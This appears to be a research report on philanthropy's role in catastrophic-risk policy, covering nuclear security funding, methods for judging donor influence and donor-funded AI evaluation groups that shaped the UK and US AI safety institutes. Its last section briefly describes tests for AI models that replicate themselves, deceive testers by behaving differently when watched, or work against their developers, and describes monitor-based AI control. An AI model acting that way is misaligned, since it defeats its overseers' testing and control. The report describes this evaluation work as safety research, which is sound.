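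That programme helped remove the last of Vinca's used fuel in 2010, so the American government eventually supported the work it had been unable to fund in 2002. The work also cost more than NTI's gift. The IAEA signed a 4.3 million dollar contract to begin preparing the used fuel and was negotiating another for nearly 5.5 million to transport it.

### Buffett's offer for a fuel bank

A country with nuclear power stations needs low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for bombs. If it fears foreign suppliers will cut it off, it may build its own enrichment plant, but the same technology can also make uranium for weapons. Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the IAEA, had been proposing international control of such technology since 2003. A fuel bank would give countries a supply of last resort and so one less reason to enrich uranium themselves.

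NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank* describes how Nunn took the idea to Buffett. They expected a bank to cost 150 million dollars, including enough uranium to refuel a large reactor three times. In September 2006 NTI offered 50 million dollars of Buffett's money, provided that the IAEA approved the bank and raised another 100 million in cash or uranium.

Kuwait's pledge in 2009 met the first condition. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, although some developing countries had worried that it would weaken their right to enrich uranium. The bank opened in Kazakhstan in August 2017, almost eleven years after the offer, and received its uranium in 2019.

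| Donor | Contribution |
| --- | --- |
| NTI, with Buffett's money | $50 million |
| United States | $49.5 million |
| European Union | €22.8 million received, of up to €24.4 million pledged |
| Kuwait | $10 million |
| United Arab Emirates | $10 million |
| Norway | $5 million |
| Kazakhstan | $400,000, plus the site and other help |

These amounts come from NTI's *IAEA LEU Bank Donors*, which also lists 10,000 euros from an industry body. Governments supplied about 100 million dollars in all, or two dollars for every dollar from Buffett. This leverage ratio of two may overstate the gift's effect, because it counts all the government money as a result of the gift. The United States and Russia also created their own fuel reserves around 2010 without a private gift, so governments already had some interest in the idea.

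Even so, Buffett's offer probably brought about the international bank, or at least brought it forward. ElBaradei had spent three years promoting international control without raising the money, and governments met the target less than three years after the offer. The IAEA says the donations will cover at least 20 years of operation, so the bank does not depend on annual votes. But the donors have made no permanent commitment, and the bank will need new funding to continue once the donations run out.

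It is much harder to show that the bank has prevented anyone from enriching uranium. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States, years before the bank opened, and Iran continued to enrich uranium after Buffett's offer.

### MacArthur's 2015 goal

According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, the foundation had given 460 million dollars to nuclear security over three decades, including the 1980s grants that preceded Nunn-Lugar. In 2015 it made nuclear security one of four "Big Bets", which were time-limited programmes with very ambitious goals. The nuclear programme aimed to end production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium and eliminate existing stocks.

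MacArthur hoped for stronger nuclear treaties and institutions by 2025 and an international agreement on nuclear material by 2030. Only governments could make such an agreement, so the foundation funded people who might persuade them, including policy researchers, organisers of unofficial talks between rival countries, and young experts.

The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* puts MacArthur's grants from 2014 to 2021 at 104 million dollars to 87 organisations. The foundation's evaluators counted 100.8 million dollars to 88 organisations by June 2020. The first count's later end date probably explains most of the difference in money, but the difference in the number of organisations is unexplained.

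### What the evaluators found

MacArthur hired the consulting firm ORS Impact in 2017 to track the programme. The *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) used interviews, surveys, grant reports and records of legislation to assess whether grantees had improved matters, held them steady or only slowed a decline. It found that most of the gains in protecting treaties and keeping countries talking had only slowed a decline.

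Grantees had some successes at the national level. They contributed to the closure of a plutonium fuel plant in South Carolina and to a decision to fund research on running US naval submarines on low-enriched uranium. They also helped Japan find options for its surplus plutonium and Finland plan long-term storage. But Gienapp and colleagues could not tell how these decisions would lead to a worldwide agreement.

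The political setting had also deteriorated. The United States had withdrawn from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the nuclear agreement with Iran. Talks on banning the production of fissile material for weapons had stalled, and the evaluators doubted that grantees could restart them. The evaluators concluded that there was no clear "line of sight" from MacArthur's grants to its goals for 2025 and 2030.

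The limited progress does not show that the grants were a poor use of money. Gienapp and colleagues say it might reflect a hostile political climate, weak evidence or flaws in the foundation's plan, and they do not settle which mattered most. In its summary of the evaluation, the MacArthur Foundation warns that the findings cover only this strategy and should not be used to judge nuclear philanthropy in general.

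### Why MacArthur left, and what grantees answered

MacArthur decided to end the programme in late 2020 and told its grantees in February 2021. Valerie Chang, who ran it, cited the missing line of sight as the reason. The foundation's president, John Palfrey, later said in Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* that a foundation has to end some programmes if it wants to respond to changing times and support a wider range of organisations.

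Staff changes may have made the decision easier. In 2019, Palfrey had succeeded Julia Stasch, who introduced the Big Bets. Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme, left in 2020 to run the Ploughshares Fund, a smaller nuclear grantmaker.

The Arms Control Association, which received $400,000 a year from MacArthur towards a budget of $1.6 million, asked why the foundation had not simply changed its goal. Its director, Daryl Kimball, told Inside Philanthropy that governments and experts had been trying to end production of this material since the 1960s, so nobody should have expected success within five or ten years. His reply is strong because MacArthur had chosen a goal that its grantees could not achieve by themselves, and then treated the lack of progress as a reason to leave the field.

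Michael Krepon, a veteran arms control analyst whose work MacArthur had supported, went further in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*. He argues that success in this field often means that something terrible does not happen, and that every year without a nuclear disaster counts as a success for donors. He is right that prevention is easy to overlook, but his standard would justify almost any grant, however ineffective, until a bomb went off. Donors still need a way to tell useful prevention from useless activity, and the national decisions in the evaluation are better evidence of the grantees' effectiveness than the absence of war.

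MacArthur gave its grantees time to prepare. It committed about $30 million to a final round of grants, which gave flexible support to established organisations and funded newcomers to the field, research questioning nuclear deterrence, and work on the security risks of nuclear power. It stopped making nuclear grants in 2023 and formally closed the programme the next year.

### Whether the gap was 45 percent or 5 million dollars

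MacArthur estimated that it had provided about 45 percent of philanthropic funding for groups working on nuclear issues. Alexandra Toma, in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022), nevertheless expected a shortfall of only about 5 million dollars a year after MacArthur's exit. Toma ran the Peace and Security Funders Group and based her estimate on data from the Peace and Security Funding Index, which the group compiles with the data organisation Candid.

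The 45 percent figure covers all of MacArthur's giving, while Toma's 5 million dollars is the gap that would remain after a new donor replaced part of it. In her data, private donors gave about 47 million dollars a year to nuclear work, including an average of about 15 million from MacArthur between 2014 and 2020. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, expected to give around 10 million a year, which would leave 5 million of MacArthur's funding unreplaced.

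That still makes MacArthur's share only 32 percent. The rest of the disagreement may come from counting different years and grants. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* puts the foundation's nuclear grants at around $20 million a year from 2015, which would bring its share close to MacArthur's own estimate.

| | MacArthur at $15 million a year | MacArthur at $20 million a year |
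| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the $47 million total | 32% | 43% |
| Gap if Longview gives nothing | $15 million | $20 million |
| Gap if Longview gives $10 million | $5 million | $10 million |

MacArthur may also have measured its share of a smaller field, mainly American charities and research centres. In either case, Toma's low figure depends on money that Longview had not yet given. Toma still predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", because a new donor might choose different organisations and some of MacArthur's grantees had few other large funders. She was also writing to persuade donors to enter the field, so she had reason to stress the danger.

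She forecast that private nuclear funding would fall from $47 million a year to about $42 million after 2023. Actual giving may have differed.

### Work that governments leave to donors

If governments had been free-riding on MacArthur, we would expect them to have replaced its funding once it announced that it was leaving. They had almost three years' notice and did not. The simplest explanation is that they did not want to fund most of the work MacArthur had supported.

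Officials in Washington wanted the uranium out of Vinca and could check that it had gone. The donors to the fuel bank wanted a reserve under international control and got one. In both cases the result would have been the same whether a government or a charity paid. But the officials in charge of missiles have little reason to commission a study arguing that the government should build fewer of them. If they did pay for one, readers would wonder what the researchers had left out.

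Toma argues that private money provides a check on governments, whose nuclear policies serve their own countries' security and may conflict with everyone else's. The United States alone planned to spend about $63 billion a year on its nuclear forces, roughly 1,300 times what all private donors gave to nuclear work. People who depended on that government for their income would be in a weak position to criticize it. Independent evaluators of AI systems have a similar problem if the state or the companies they examine pay for their work.

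Governments sometimes pay for criticism of themselves. Congress funds the Government Accountability Office, which regularly reports on delays and overspending in nuclear weapons programmes. Legislators have reason to support this work because it helps them supervise the executive. But the office mostly examines how well programmes are run, whereas many of MacArthur's grantees questioned whether the country should have them at all.

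Training is a less clear case. The US Energy Department pays for fellowships that prepare young people to work on nuclear security, so governments will fund training that meets their own need for staff. They have less reason to train people who will spend their careers at campaign groups. Unofficial talks are also a less clear case. Diplomats may find it useful for retired officials to meet their counterparts from a hostile country, but these meetings are valuable partly because neither government is responsible for what the participants say.

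### The field after MacArthur

Many organisations survived the first years after MacArthur's exit, but with less secure funding. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on interviews with 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. In its final round of grants, MacArthur gave $12.8 million to ten established organisations. Nearly half had found some replacement money, but most still doubted that they could continue as before. About two felt that they or the field were in crisis, and about two were confident.

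The evaluation rated this part of the final round as making "good progress", which seems generous given that more than half of the organisations had replaced none of the money. The evaluation also found that the field as a whole had fewer resources. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of scarce funding and poor working conditions. MacArthur had spent 5.5 million dollars of the final round on bringing in new people and organisations, so some of that investment was already being lost.

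The effects of MacArthur's withdrawal depended on how much an organisation had relied on its funding. Rachel Bronson, who then led the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, told Inside Philanthropy in 2024 that the withdrawal was proving disruptive. John Tierney of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation said his organisation was stable and would adjust.

Carnegie and Ploughshares remained, and the Skoll Foundation said in 2024 that it had no plans to change its nuclear work. But the field had already lost other donors, including the Hewlett Foundation, which made the last grants of its seven-year nuclear programme in 2014, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015). With so few large funders, one board's change of priorities can affect dozens of organisations.

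Demand for their work has not fallen in the same way. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Two years earlier, Palfrey had said he was confident MacArthur would fund peace and security in some form after 2026, though with a different strategy.

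## How to judge whether philanthropy caused a government programme

Private donors often paid for work on catastrophic risks before governments did. We would expect this order whether the donors' money caused the public programmes or made no difference.

A foundation can usually act faster than a government. If an epidemic alarmed both on the same day, the foundation's money might arrive in three months and the government's in two years, so the government would seem to have followed the foundation's lead. Donors also look for causes that officials are ready to take up, so a coming change in policy may have attracted the grant rather than resulted from it.

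To show that the donors mattered, a researcher has to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without their money. Nobody can observe this directly, but several methods help narrow it down.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

In political science, process tracing means closely studying the sequence of events within one case. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) classifies evidence by how much finding it would strengthen a claim and how much failing to find it would weaken the claim.

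A claim that fails a hoop test can be ruled out. For example, if a foundation's study shaped a law, someone who helped draft the law must have known about the study's ideas beforehand. Passing this test is only weak evidence for the claim, because officials come across many studies. The claim that NASA took the design of NEO Surveyor from Sentinel fails a hoop test, because JPL proposed its telescope six years before B612 announced Sentinel.

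A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false. Such evidence strongly supports the claim, but its absence weakens the claim only somewhat. The wording of the Nunn-Lugar bill closely matches that of the Harvard study, which is smoking-gun evidence that the study shaped the bill's argument. The match is much weaker evidence that the study got the bill through the Senate, since senators could have had other reasons to vote for it.

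Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose a historian thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a study influenced a law. If it did, there is a 95 percent chance that the drafters read it, and if it did not, there is a 50 percent chance. Learning that they read it raises the historian's estimate only to 66 percent, but learning that they did not lowers it to 9 percent. Now suppose the chance of finding wording copied from the study is 30 percent if it influenced the law and 2 percent if it did not. Finding copied wording raises the estimate from 50 to 94 percent, and finding none lowers it only to 42 percent.

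Most evidence is weaker than either of these. Collier calls it a "straw in the wind", though several pieces of such evidence together can make a good case. How much a clue proves also depends on what the researcher assumes about coincidences. Collier's running example is a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse trainer is found dead with a surgical knife. The knife confirms that he meant to harm the horse if it would be extraordinary for a trainer to carry one, but it is only a hint if that would be a little odd.

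In a 2019 addendum, Collier writes that rival explanations can sometimes both be true. The Soviet requests for help and Ashton Carter's briefing may both have been necessary for the 1991 law, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence against the other.

### Contribution analysis, comparisons and interviews

Contribution analysis asks an easier question, which is whether a programme made some difference to a result that had many causes. ILAC's *Contribution Analysis*, a 2008 guide by the evaluator John Mayne, sets four conditions for answering yes:

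1. The programme had a plausible account of how it would work, and at least some of the main people involved agreed with it.
2. The programme carried out its planned activities.
3. The expected chain of results occurred.
4. The evaluator examined other influences, and either ruled them out or gave them their share of the credit.

The nuclear fuel bank meets the first three conditions well, while MacArthur's plan for a worldwide agreement on nuclear material failed the third. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet for a law, because an evaluator would need to know why hundreds of legislators voted as they did.

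Comparisons give more direct evidence of what would have happened without philanthropy. A researcher can compare a successful bill with an earlier attempt that failed, as Soskis did with Nunn-Lugar, or one country with another that had fewer foundation-funded experts. Researchers can also compare organisations. According to Open Philanthropy, Soskis contrasted the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank with a major private donor, with similar think tanks that lacked such funding, some of which had ended up bidding for short-term contracts from governments and UN agencies. This is good evidence that the donor's money gave the center independence, though it does not show that the independence changed any policy.

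Interviews can uncover conversations and discarded drafts that no public document records. Recollections are less reliable on details. For example, Carter and Perry's book, published eight years after the Senate vote, gave the wrong date for it. Officials may also prefer to credit their own judgement, or may overstate the role of a foundation that has helped their careers. A careful interviewer would ask what changed an official's mind before mentioning any foundation, include people who opposed the programme, and check the answers against documents from the time.

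Accounts of the same event can differ a lot in how much credit they give philanthropy. Gloria Duffy wrote for the Commonwealth Club that scholars funded mainly by the Carnegie Corporation conceived the Nunn-Lugar approach. A case study in Joel Fleishman's casebook on foundations, which Soskis quotes, says that drawing a straight line from the grants to the law "would be a gross oversimplification".

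### Why measuring one grant at a time fails

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argue in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011) that it is almost impossible for foundations to know which of their grants worked when the aim is to change policy.

Teles and Schmitt compare two American campaigns that reached a climax in 2010. Supporters of health care reform had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over decades on research, coalitions and publicity, and Congress passed their bill. Supporters of a cap on carbon emissions had campaigned for more than a decade using many of the same methods, with help from large businesses and an Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think luck may have been the main difference. A foundation that graded its climate grants that year would have recorded a failure, even if it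 had chosen them as well as other donors chose their health grants.

Interim goals do not solve the problem. An issue can make no progress for years and then move suddenly, and an early victory can make a larger one harder by satisfying politicians or provoking opponents. One organisation's work may also help another, for example when staff it trained move there. Teles and Schmitt therefore recommend that donors back many different approaches, expect most of them to fail, and judge the whole portfolio over as long a period as possible. They would also rather evaluate organisations than grants, by asking whether a group adapts well and whether policymakers listen to it.

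A long evaluation period matters because a law can lose its effect after Congress passes it. If an evaluation of pandemic grants had ended in December 2022, it would have counted the new White House preparedness office as a success, but by 2025 the office had almost no staff.

Teles and Schmitt's approach relies heavily on the judgement of people close to the organisations. They admit that groups competing for money may judge each other too harshly, that friends may be too kind, and that all advocates have reason to exaggerate their importance. A grant officer who has supported the same groups for ten years may also find it hard to conclude that they achieved nothing. And if a donor expects most grants to fail, almost any number of failures can seem acceptable. Outside studies of particular decisions are still useful as a check, even if they cannot estimate the value of each grant.

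### The leverage ratio and the speed-up calculation

A leverage ratio is the government money divided by the philanthropic money said to have brought it about. Suppose a foundation spends 5 million dollars on research and briefings, and a government programme follows that costs 400 million dollars a year for 20 years. The government spends 8 billion dollars in total, so the foundation could claim a ratio of 1,600 to 1.

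This claim assumes that the government would never have acted without the foundation. Suppose instead that the government was likely to act eventually, and that the grant had a 50 percent chance of making the programme start one year earlier. On average, the grant moved 200 million dollars forward, which is half of 400 million. The ratio falls to 40 to 1.

Even this figure does not mean that the government spent an extra $200 million. If the programme lasts 20 years whenever it starts, starting a year sooner does not change total spending, and the public's protection both begins and ends a year sooner.

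The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumed effect of the 5 million dollar grant | Average public money affected | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certainly caused the whole programme | $8 billion | 1,600 |
| 50% chance of starting three years earlier | $600 million | 120 |
| 5% chance that there would otherwise be no programme | $400 million | 80 |
| 50% chance of starting one year earlier | $200 million | 40 |
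| 50% chance of starting two months earlier | $33 million | 7 |
| 10% chance of starting two months earlier | $7 million | 1.3 |

A 5 percent chance that the programme would never have existed counts for twice as much as a 50 percent chance of a one-year delay. A 1 percent chance would give a ratio of only 16, but no historian could tell a 1 percent chance from a 5 percent chance.

The estimate of the philanthropic cost may also be too low. Suppose three other donors each spent 5 million dollars on work that the programme also needed. The full cost was then 20 million, and the ratio falls from 40 to 10. If the four donors also made nine failed attempts that cost 20 million each, they spent 200 million dollars in total to bring forward 200 million of public money, a ratio of 1.

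Real claims are just as sensitive to how much credit the funder deserves. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discusses the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's campaign against smoking in *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*. The foundation spent about 700 million dollars, and its evaluation estimated that the work had reduced the number of smokers by between 5.3 and 14.2 million. That implies a cost of about 50 to 130 dollars per person. If the foundation deserved only a quarter of the credit, the cost would be four times as high. Karnofsky had not checked the figures, and he found that the largest claims about philanthropy and policy were generally the hardest to assess.

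### Why moved money is not the same as reduced risk

Government money has other uses, so a donor who redirects it also causes a loss elsewhere. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) illustrates this with an imaginary pill. A charity spends 5,000 dollars on the pill and persuades a government to spend another 5,000, and together they save 1,000 lives. The government's money would otherwise have saved 250 lives, so the charity's gain is 750 lives, at about 6.67 dollars each. Ignoring those 250 lives would give a cost of 5 dollars per life.

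The Cato Institute notes that the first 400 million dollars for Nunn-Lugar came from the Pentagon's operations and maintenance accounts. The fair measure of the programme's benefit is how much more safety that money bought by securing Soviet weapons than it would have bought in those accounts. The difference was probably large, but smaller than the total safety the 400 million dollars bought.

The timing of the danger matters as well. Suppose the illustrative programme lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. If philanthropy has an even chance of starting it one year earlier, the chance of preventing a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. That chance rises to 1 in 200 if the danger is greater in that first year and the programme lowers it from 5 percent to 4. It falls close to zero if officials spend the first year hiring staff and negotiating agreements. The leverage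 ratio is 40 in all three cases, so it does not reflect these differences.

Evaluators are unsure about causation even for smaller, more measurable policies. GiveWell (2017) estimated that a grant to prevent suicides through pesticide bans in India and Nepal was about nine times as cost-effective as giving cash to very poor people. The most uncertain inputs included the chance that the grantee's work would lead to bans and how heavily to count the governments' costs. GiveWell's *Center for Global Development* (2024) describes a grant for research on why other funders do not support the projects GiveWell finds promising. GiveWell funded this research because it is often unsure whether those funders would step in. GiveWell (2024) says it publishes ranges for such estimates, which is more honest than publishing a single leverage ratio.

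### Biases in the historical record

Foundations support some of the research on what philanthropy achieved. Michael Krepon wrote a book on arms control with MacArthur's help and later, in an appeal for new donors, called philanthropy "central to the success of arms control". A post on Arms Control Wonk (2012) was more cautious, saying that nuclear restraint had many causes besides philanthropy. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) commissioned Soskis's review of Nunn-Lugar, according to its *History of Philanthropy*. Soskis said that a similar law might have passed without the foundations, so his review was not simply an advertisement. A funder can still influence the record by choosing which events historians study, and Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* says that the grantmaker wanted "to learn from successful examples".

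Failed grants leave fewer records than successful ones because they usually end with a report to the donor and no government programme for a historian to explain. Sentinel is an exception because B612 had announced it publicly and NASA's officials had to account for their agreement. Karnofsky found that most histories of philanthropy did not try to list the cases where foundations had an effect or failed to have one.

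People also tend to remember old successes better than old projects that achieved less. A GiveWell reviewer found 14 of the 100 cases in Fleishman's casebook especially impressive. These included nine of the 22 or so cases from before 1950 (about 40 percent), but only five of the 78 or so later cases (about 6 percent). The reviewer suggests that good opportunities may have become scarcer. Another possible reason is that people had forgotten the less impressive early projects by the time anyone compiled a casebook.

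Philanthropy looks more influential than it was when donors and governments respond to the same event, because their spending will rise together even if neither affects the other. Ebola prompted both foundations and governments to pay for CEPI, and the collapse of the Soviet Union drew the attention of both scholars and senators.

### The historical cases compared

In the table below, "high" means the stated result would very probably have been different without the donors, "medium" means it probably would have been different, and "low" means it probably would not have been. Each grade is a judgement and applies only to the result beside it.

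| Case | Form of handoff | Strongest evidence for influence | Strongest rival cause | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rockefeller health work | Mexico absorbed a campaign; governments built WHO | Former fellows filled Mexico's health posts | Governments already wanted health agencies | Medium for methods and staff; low for WHO's existence |
| Crop centres and CGIAR | Governments became majority funders | Foundations created the first centres, and aid agencies joined after the harvests improved | Growing government aid for farming | High for the international centres |
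| Nunn-Lugar | Government adopted an idea | The bill's findings matched the Harvard study | Nunn's own concern and Soviet requests | High for an earlier law; medium for weapons secured sooner |
| Uranium at Vinca | Government later paid for similar work | American law barred paying for the used fuel | Officials already planned other removals | High for an earlier removal; low for the later programme |
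| Nuclear fuel bank | Governments paid two-thirds | Governments met the challenge grant's terms | American and Russian interest in fuel reserves | Medium for the bank's creation |
| MacArthur's later nuclear grants | None | Grantees contributed to some national decisions | Governments' own reasons for those decisions | Low for an international agreement |
| B612 and NEO Surveyor | Government built its own version | B612 publicised the need for a space telescope | JPL's older proposal and the 2005 law | Low for the telescope |
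| Rubin Observatory mirrors | Government paid for most of the project | Mirror work began six years before federal construction money | Astronomers' strong support for the project | Medium for an earlier finish |
| Pandemic preparedness | Governments adopted some ideas | A grantee proposed the forecasting centre and helped to lead it | COVID-19 | Medium for the centre's design; low for total spending |
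| CEPI | Governments shared the cost from the start | Wellcome's director co-wrote the proposal, and both foundations made five-year pledges | Ebola and Norway's early support | Medium for an earlier launch |

The evidence is often best where the donor's role was narrow, as at Vinca. The foundations' long effort to build the field of arms control may have mattered more, but no single document or date can show its effect.

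### Why these cases cannot give a success rate

The share of rows with favourable grades mostly reflects how historians chose the cases. If foundations had started 20 such projects since 1909, ten famous ones might represent the whole group fairly well. But the same ten would be famous if foundations had started 2,000 and the others had left no record, and they would then represent the group poorly.

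The rows are also not independent. Sam Nunn was central to Nunn-Lugar, Vinca and the fuel bank, and Bill Gates or his foundation helped pay for the Rubin mirrors, some of the pandemic work and CEPI. What worked for a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee may not work for someone without his contacts. The cases span a century and involve very different governments, so their average would be a poor guide to any one of them.

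To calculate a success rate, researchers would need to list projects without knowing how they turned out. They could take every grant on catastrophic risk that several foundations made in, say, 2005, follow each for 20 years, and compare them with similar problems that had no donor. Karnofsky asked several experts for research comparing many philanthropic efforts to change policy, and concluded that none existed. He considered cataloguing the policy work of a representative set of foundations, but thought a reasonably good answer could take an enormous, long-term effort.

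## Philanthropy-funded AI testing and the first government AI institutes, 2014 to 2024

AI safety research aims to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by making them follow their users' intentions. In the part of this work called AI evaluation, researchers test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, ideally before a company releases it.

Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, an interview with Smith (2026), he argued that donors can build up expertise before a government is ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the people who have it.

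### From two research groups to a funded field

In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California did almost all AI safety work. They spent $1.75 million between them, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*.

The first large set of grants came in July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, chose 37 research teams to share about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Most of the money came from Elon Musk, who had promised $10 million for the whole programme. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the $7 million.

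Open Philanthropy then became the field's largest funder. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and Georgetown University $55 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that opened in 2019. That year it also gave $250,000 to students planning a summer course, which grew into the training programme MATS. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the first cohort had five fellows, and each cohort now has about 100.

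Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried also became important donors. Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype, is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began making grants in 2019. Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. After FTX collapsed, many recipients of the fund's later grants had to return the money.

Most of the later figures below come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which uses the funds' own grant records.

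| Year | What the figure covers | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | Spending by the two research groups | $1.75 million |
| 2015 | Spending by the whole field | $3.3 million |
| 2016 | Spending by the whole field, then more than 50 organisations | About $6.6 million |
| 2022 | Grants from the FTX and Tallinn funds only | About $39 million |
| 2023 | Grants from Open Philanthropy, Tallinn's fund and the Long-Term Future Fund | About $80 million |
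| 2024 | Grants from the same three funds | About $81 million |

These rows show rapid growth but are not a consistent series. The figures for 2015 and 2016 include research that companies paid for, while the later ones include only grants. The last two rows also include a few million dollars twice, because Open Philanthropy funds the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes its own small grants to individuals. Even the largest funder's total depends on which work is included. The *Overview* puts Open Philanthropy's 2024 giving at $63.6 million, while Coefficient Giving reports $46 million for technical AI safety alone.

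A fuller estimate for 2024 is $111.2 million. About $13 million of this came from programmes that AI companies had announced, and $10 million came from the US National Science Foundation, so the American government was already paying for some safety research. The government's programme was worth $20 million over 2023 and 2024, with $15 million from taxpayers and $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

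### What METR, Apollo and Redwood built

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano had co-founded after leading OpenAI's work on aligning language models. Open Philanthropy gave the center $1.25 million in November 2022, according to an earlier edition of the *Overview*. Future of Life Institute's *Alignment Research Center* (2023) records a grant of $1,401,000 for the new team, which was to measure how close AI models were to being dangerous and create metrics that companies could use in making commitments. Tallinn's fund also supported the team, and Longview Philanthropy recommended a grant of $220,000, according to Giving What We Can's *ARC Evals*.

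ARC Evals became known for testing "autonomous replication and adaptation", a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, obtain the money or computing power to keep running, and cope with obstacles, all without human help. To avoid letting a model try this for real, testers can split it into smaller tasks, give the model a controlled computer, and record which tasks it completes. A model that fails at several necessary steps probably could not manage the whole sequence. The team ran such tests on OpenAI and Anthropic models before the companies released them.

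The team became independent at the end of 2023 and took the name METR. Its first very large award came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors organised by the nonprofit TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR. METR takes no money from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models.

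Apollo Research announced its launch in May 2023, with some starter funding and a plan to hire staff once it had raised more (Apollo Research, 2023). It wanted to break deception by AI models into its components, build a test for each, and audit the leading companies' models as an outsider. Ordinary safety tests could miss a deceptive model because it might behave well during the test and differently afterwards. A month after the launch, Open Philanthropy awarded Apollo $1,535,480 (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, 2023), and it later gave another $2,178,700.

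Redwood Research worked mainly on making AI systems safe rather than on testing them. Open Philanthropy gave it a total of $25.4 million, with $9.42 million in four early grants, then $10.7 million in 2022 and a further $5.3 million. Redwood became best known for "AI control", which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were working against its developers. In one version, a weaker but more trusted model checks a stronger model's work and sends anything suspicious to a person.

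Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He has an interest in saying so, but the size and timing of the grants make the claim credible for Redwood and Apollo. AI companies might have hired the same researchers, who would then have been testing their employers' products.

### How Britain built its institute

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in April 2023, Computer Weekly reported. That was more than the three main private funds gave to AI safety that year, although the government's money could last for several years. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived as chair in June, the responsible department had one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November,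 after Britain hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park.

Some of the Frontier AI Taskforce's staff came from donor-funded groups. In a September 2023 progress report, the Taskforce listed researchers with experience at Redwood, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, as well as DeepMind and Microsoft (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). It did not name these recruits or say how many there were. Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety $5.16 million in November 2022. Christiano also joined the Taskforce's advisory board, alongside the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ and a senior doctor.

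The institute's leaders came mostly from companies and universities. Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield were Oxford academics. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, announced that Geoffrey Irving was joining from Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who later became chief technology officer, had come from OpenAI. The institute had 23 technical researchers by February 2024, but too little is public about their previous jobs to show what share came from philanthropic groups.

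The evidence on contracts is thinner. The Taskforce announced partnerships with ARC Evals and the Center for AI Safety and planned to work with Redwood and RAND, but it did not say whether it would pay them. Vigilance Security Magazine's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* describes three later deals as contracts, but all three were with companies. METR now lists the British institute among its funders, so METR did receive some public money. Apollo, which specialises in deceptive behaviour, was probably a partner by October 2023, because Hogarth (2023) counted 11 partner organisations and listed deceptive behaviour among their fields.

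The tests themselves are a closer match. In February 2024 Hogarth listed the abilities that UK AISI would look for in autonomous systems, including replicating themselves, deceiving humans and creating more powerful AI. ARC Evals had been testing for self-replication, and Apollo had set out to test for deception. ARC Evals had also agreed to work closely with the Taskforce before the summit, so its methods very likely influenced the government's. But a shared list of dangers does not prove that the institute reused particular tests. The institute also wrote its own testing software, Inspect, and released it for others to use, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

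The policy ideas are the hardest to trace. Evaluators wanted independent experts to test models before release, and at Bletchley nine companies agreed to let governments do so. Apollo Research's *Recommendations for the next stages of the Frontier AI Taskforce* appeared in October 2023, after the Taskforce had already chosen to concentrate on evaluations, so it could not have prompted that choice, although ARC Evals' earlier work might have.

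### The American institute's links to donors

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute two days later. The institute began work in early 2024 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

The US AI Safety Institute's clearest link to philanthropy is Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation where ARC Evals began. In April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that he would be the institute's head of AI safety, responsible for designing and running tests of advanced models. His appointment is stronger evidence of a link than his advisory role in Britain, but it concerns only one person.

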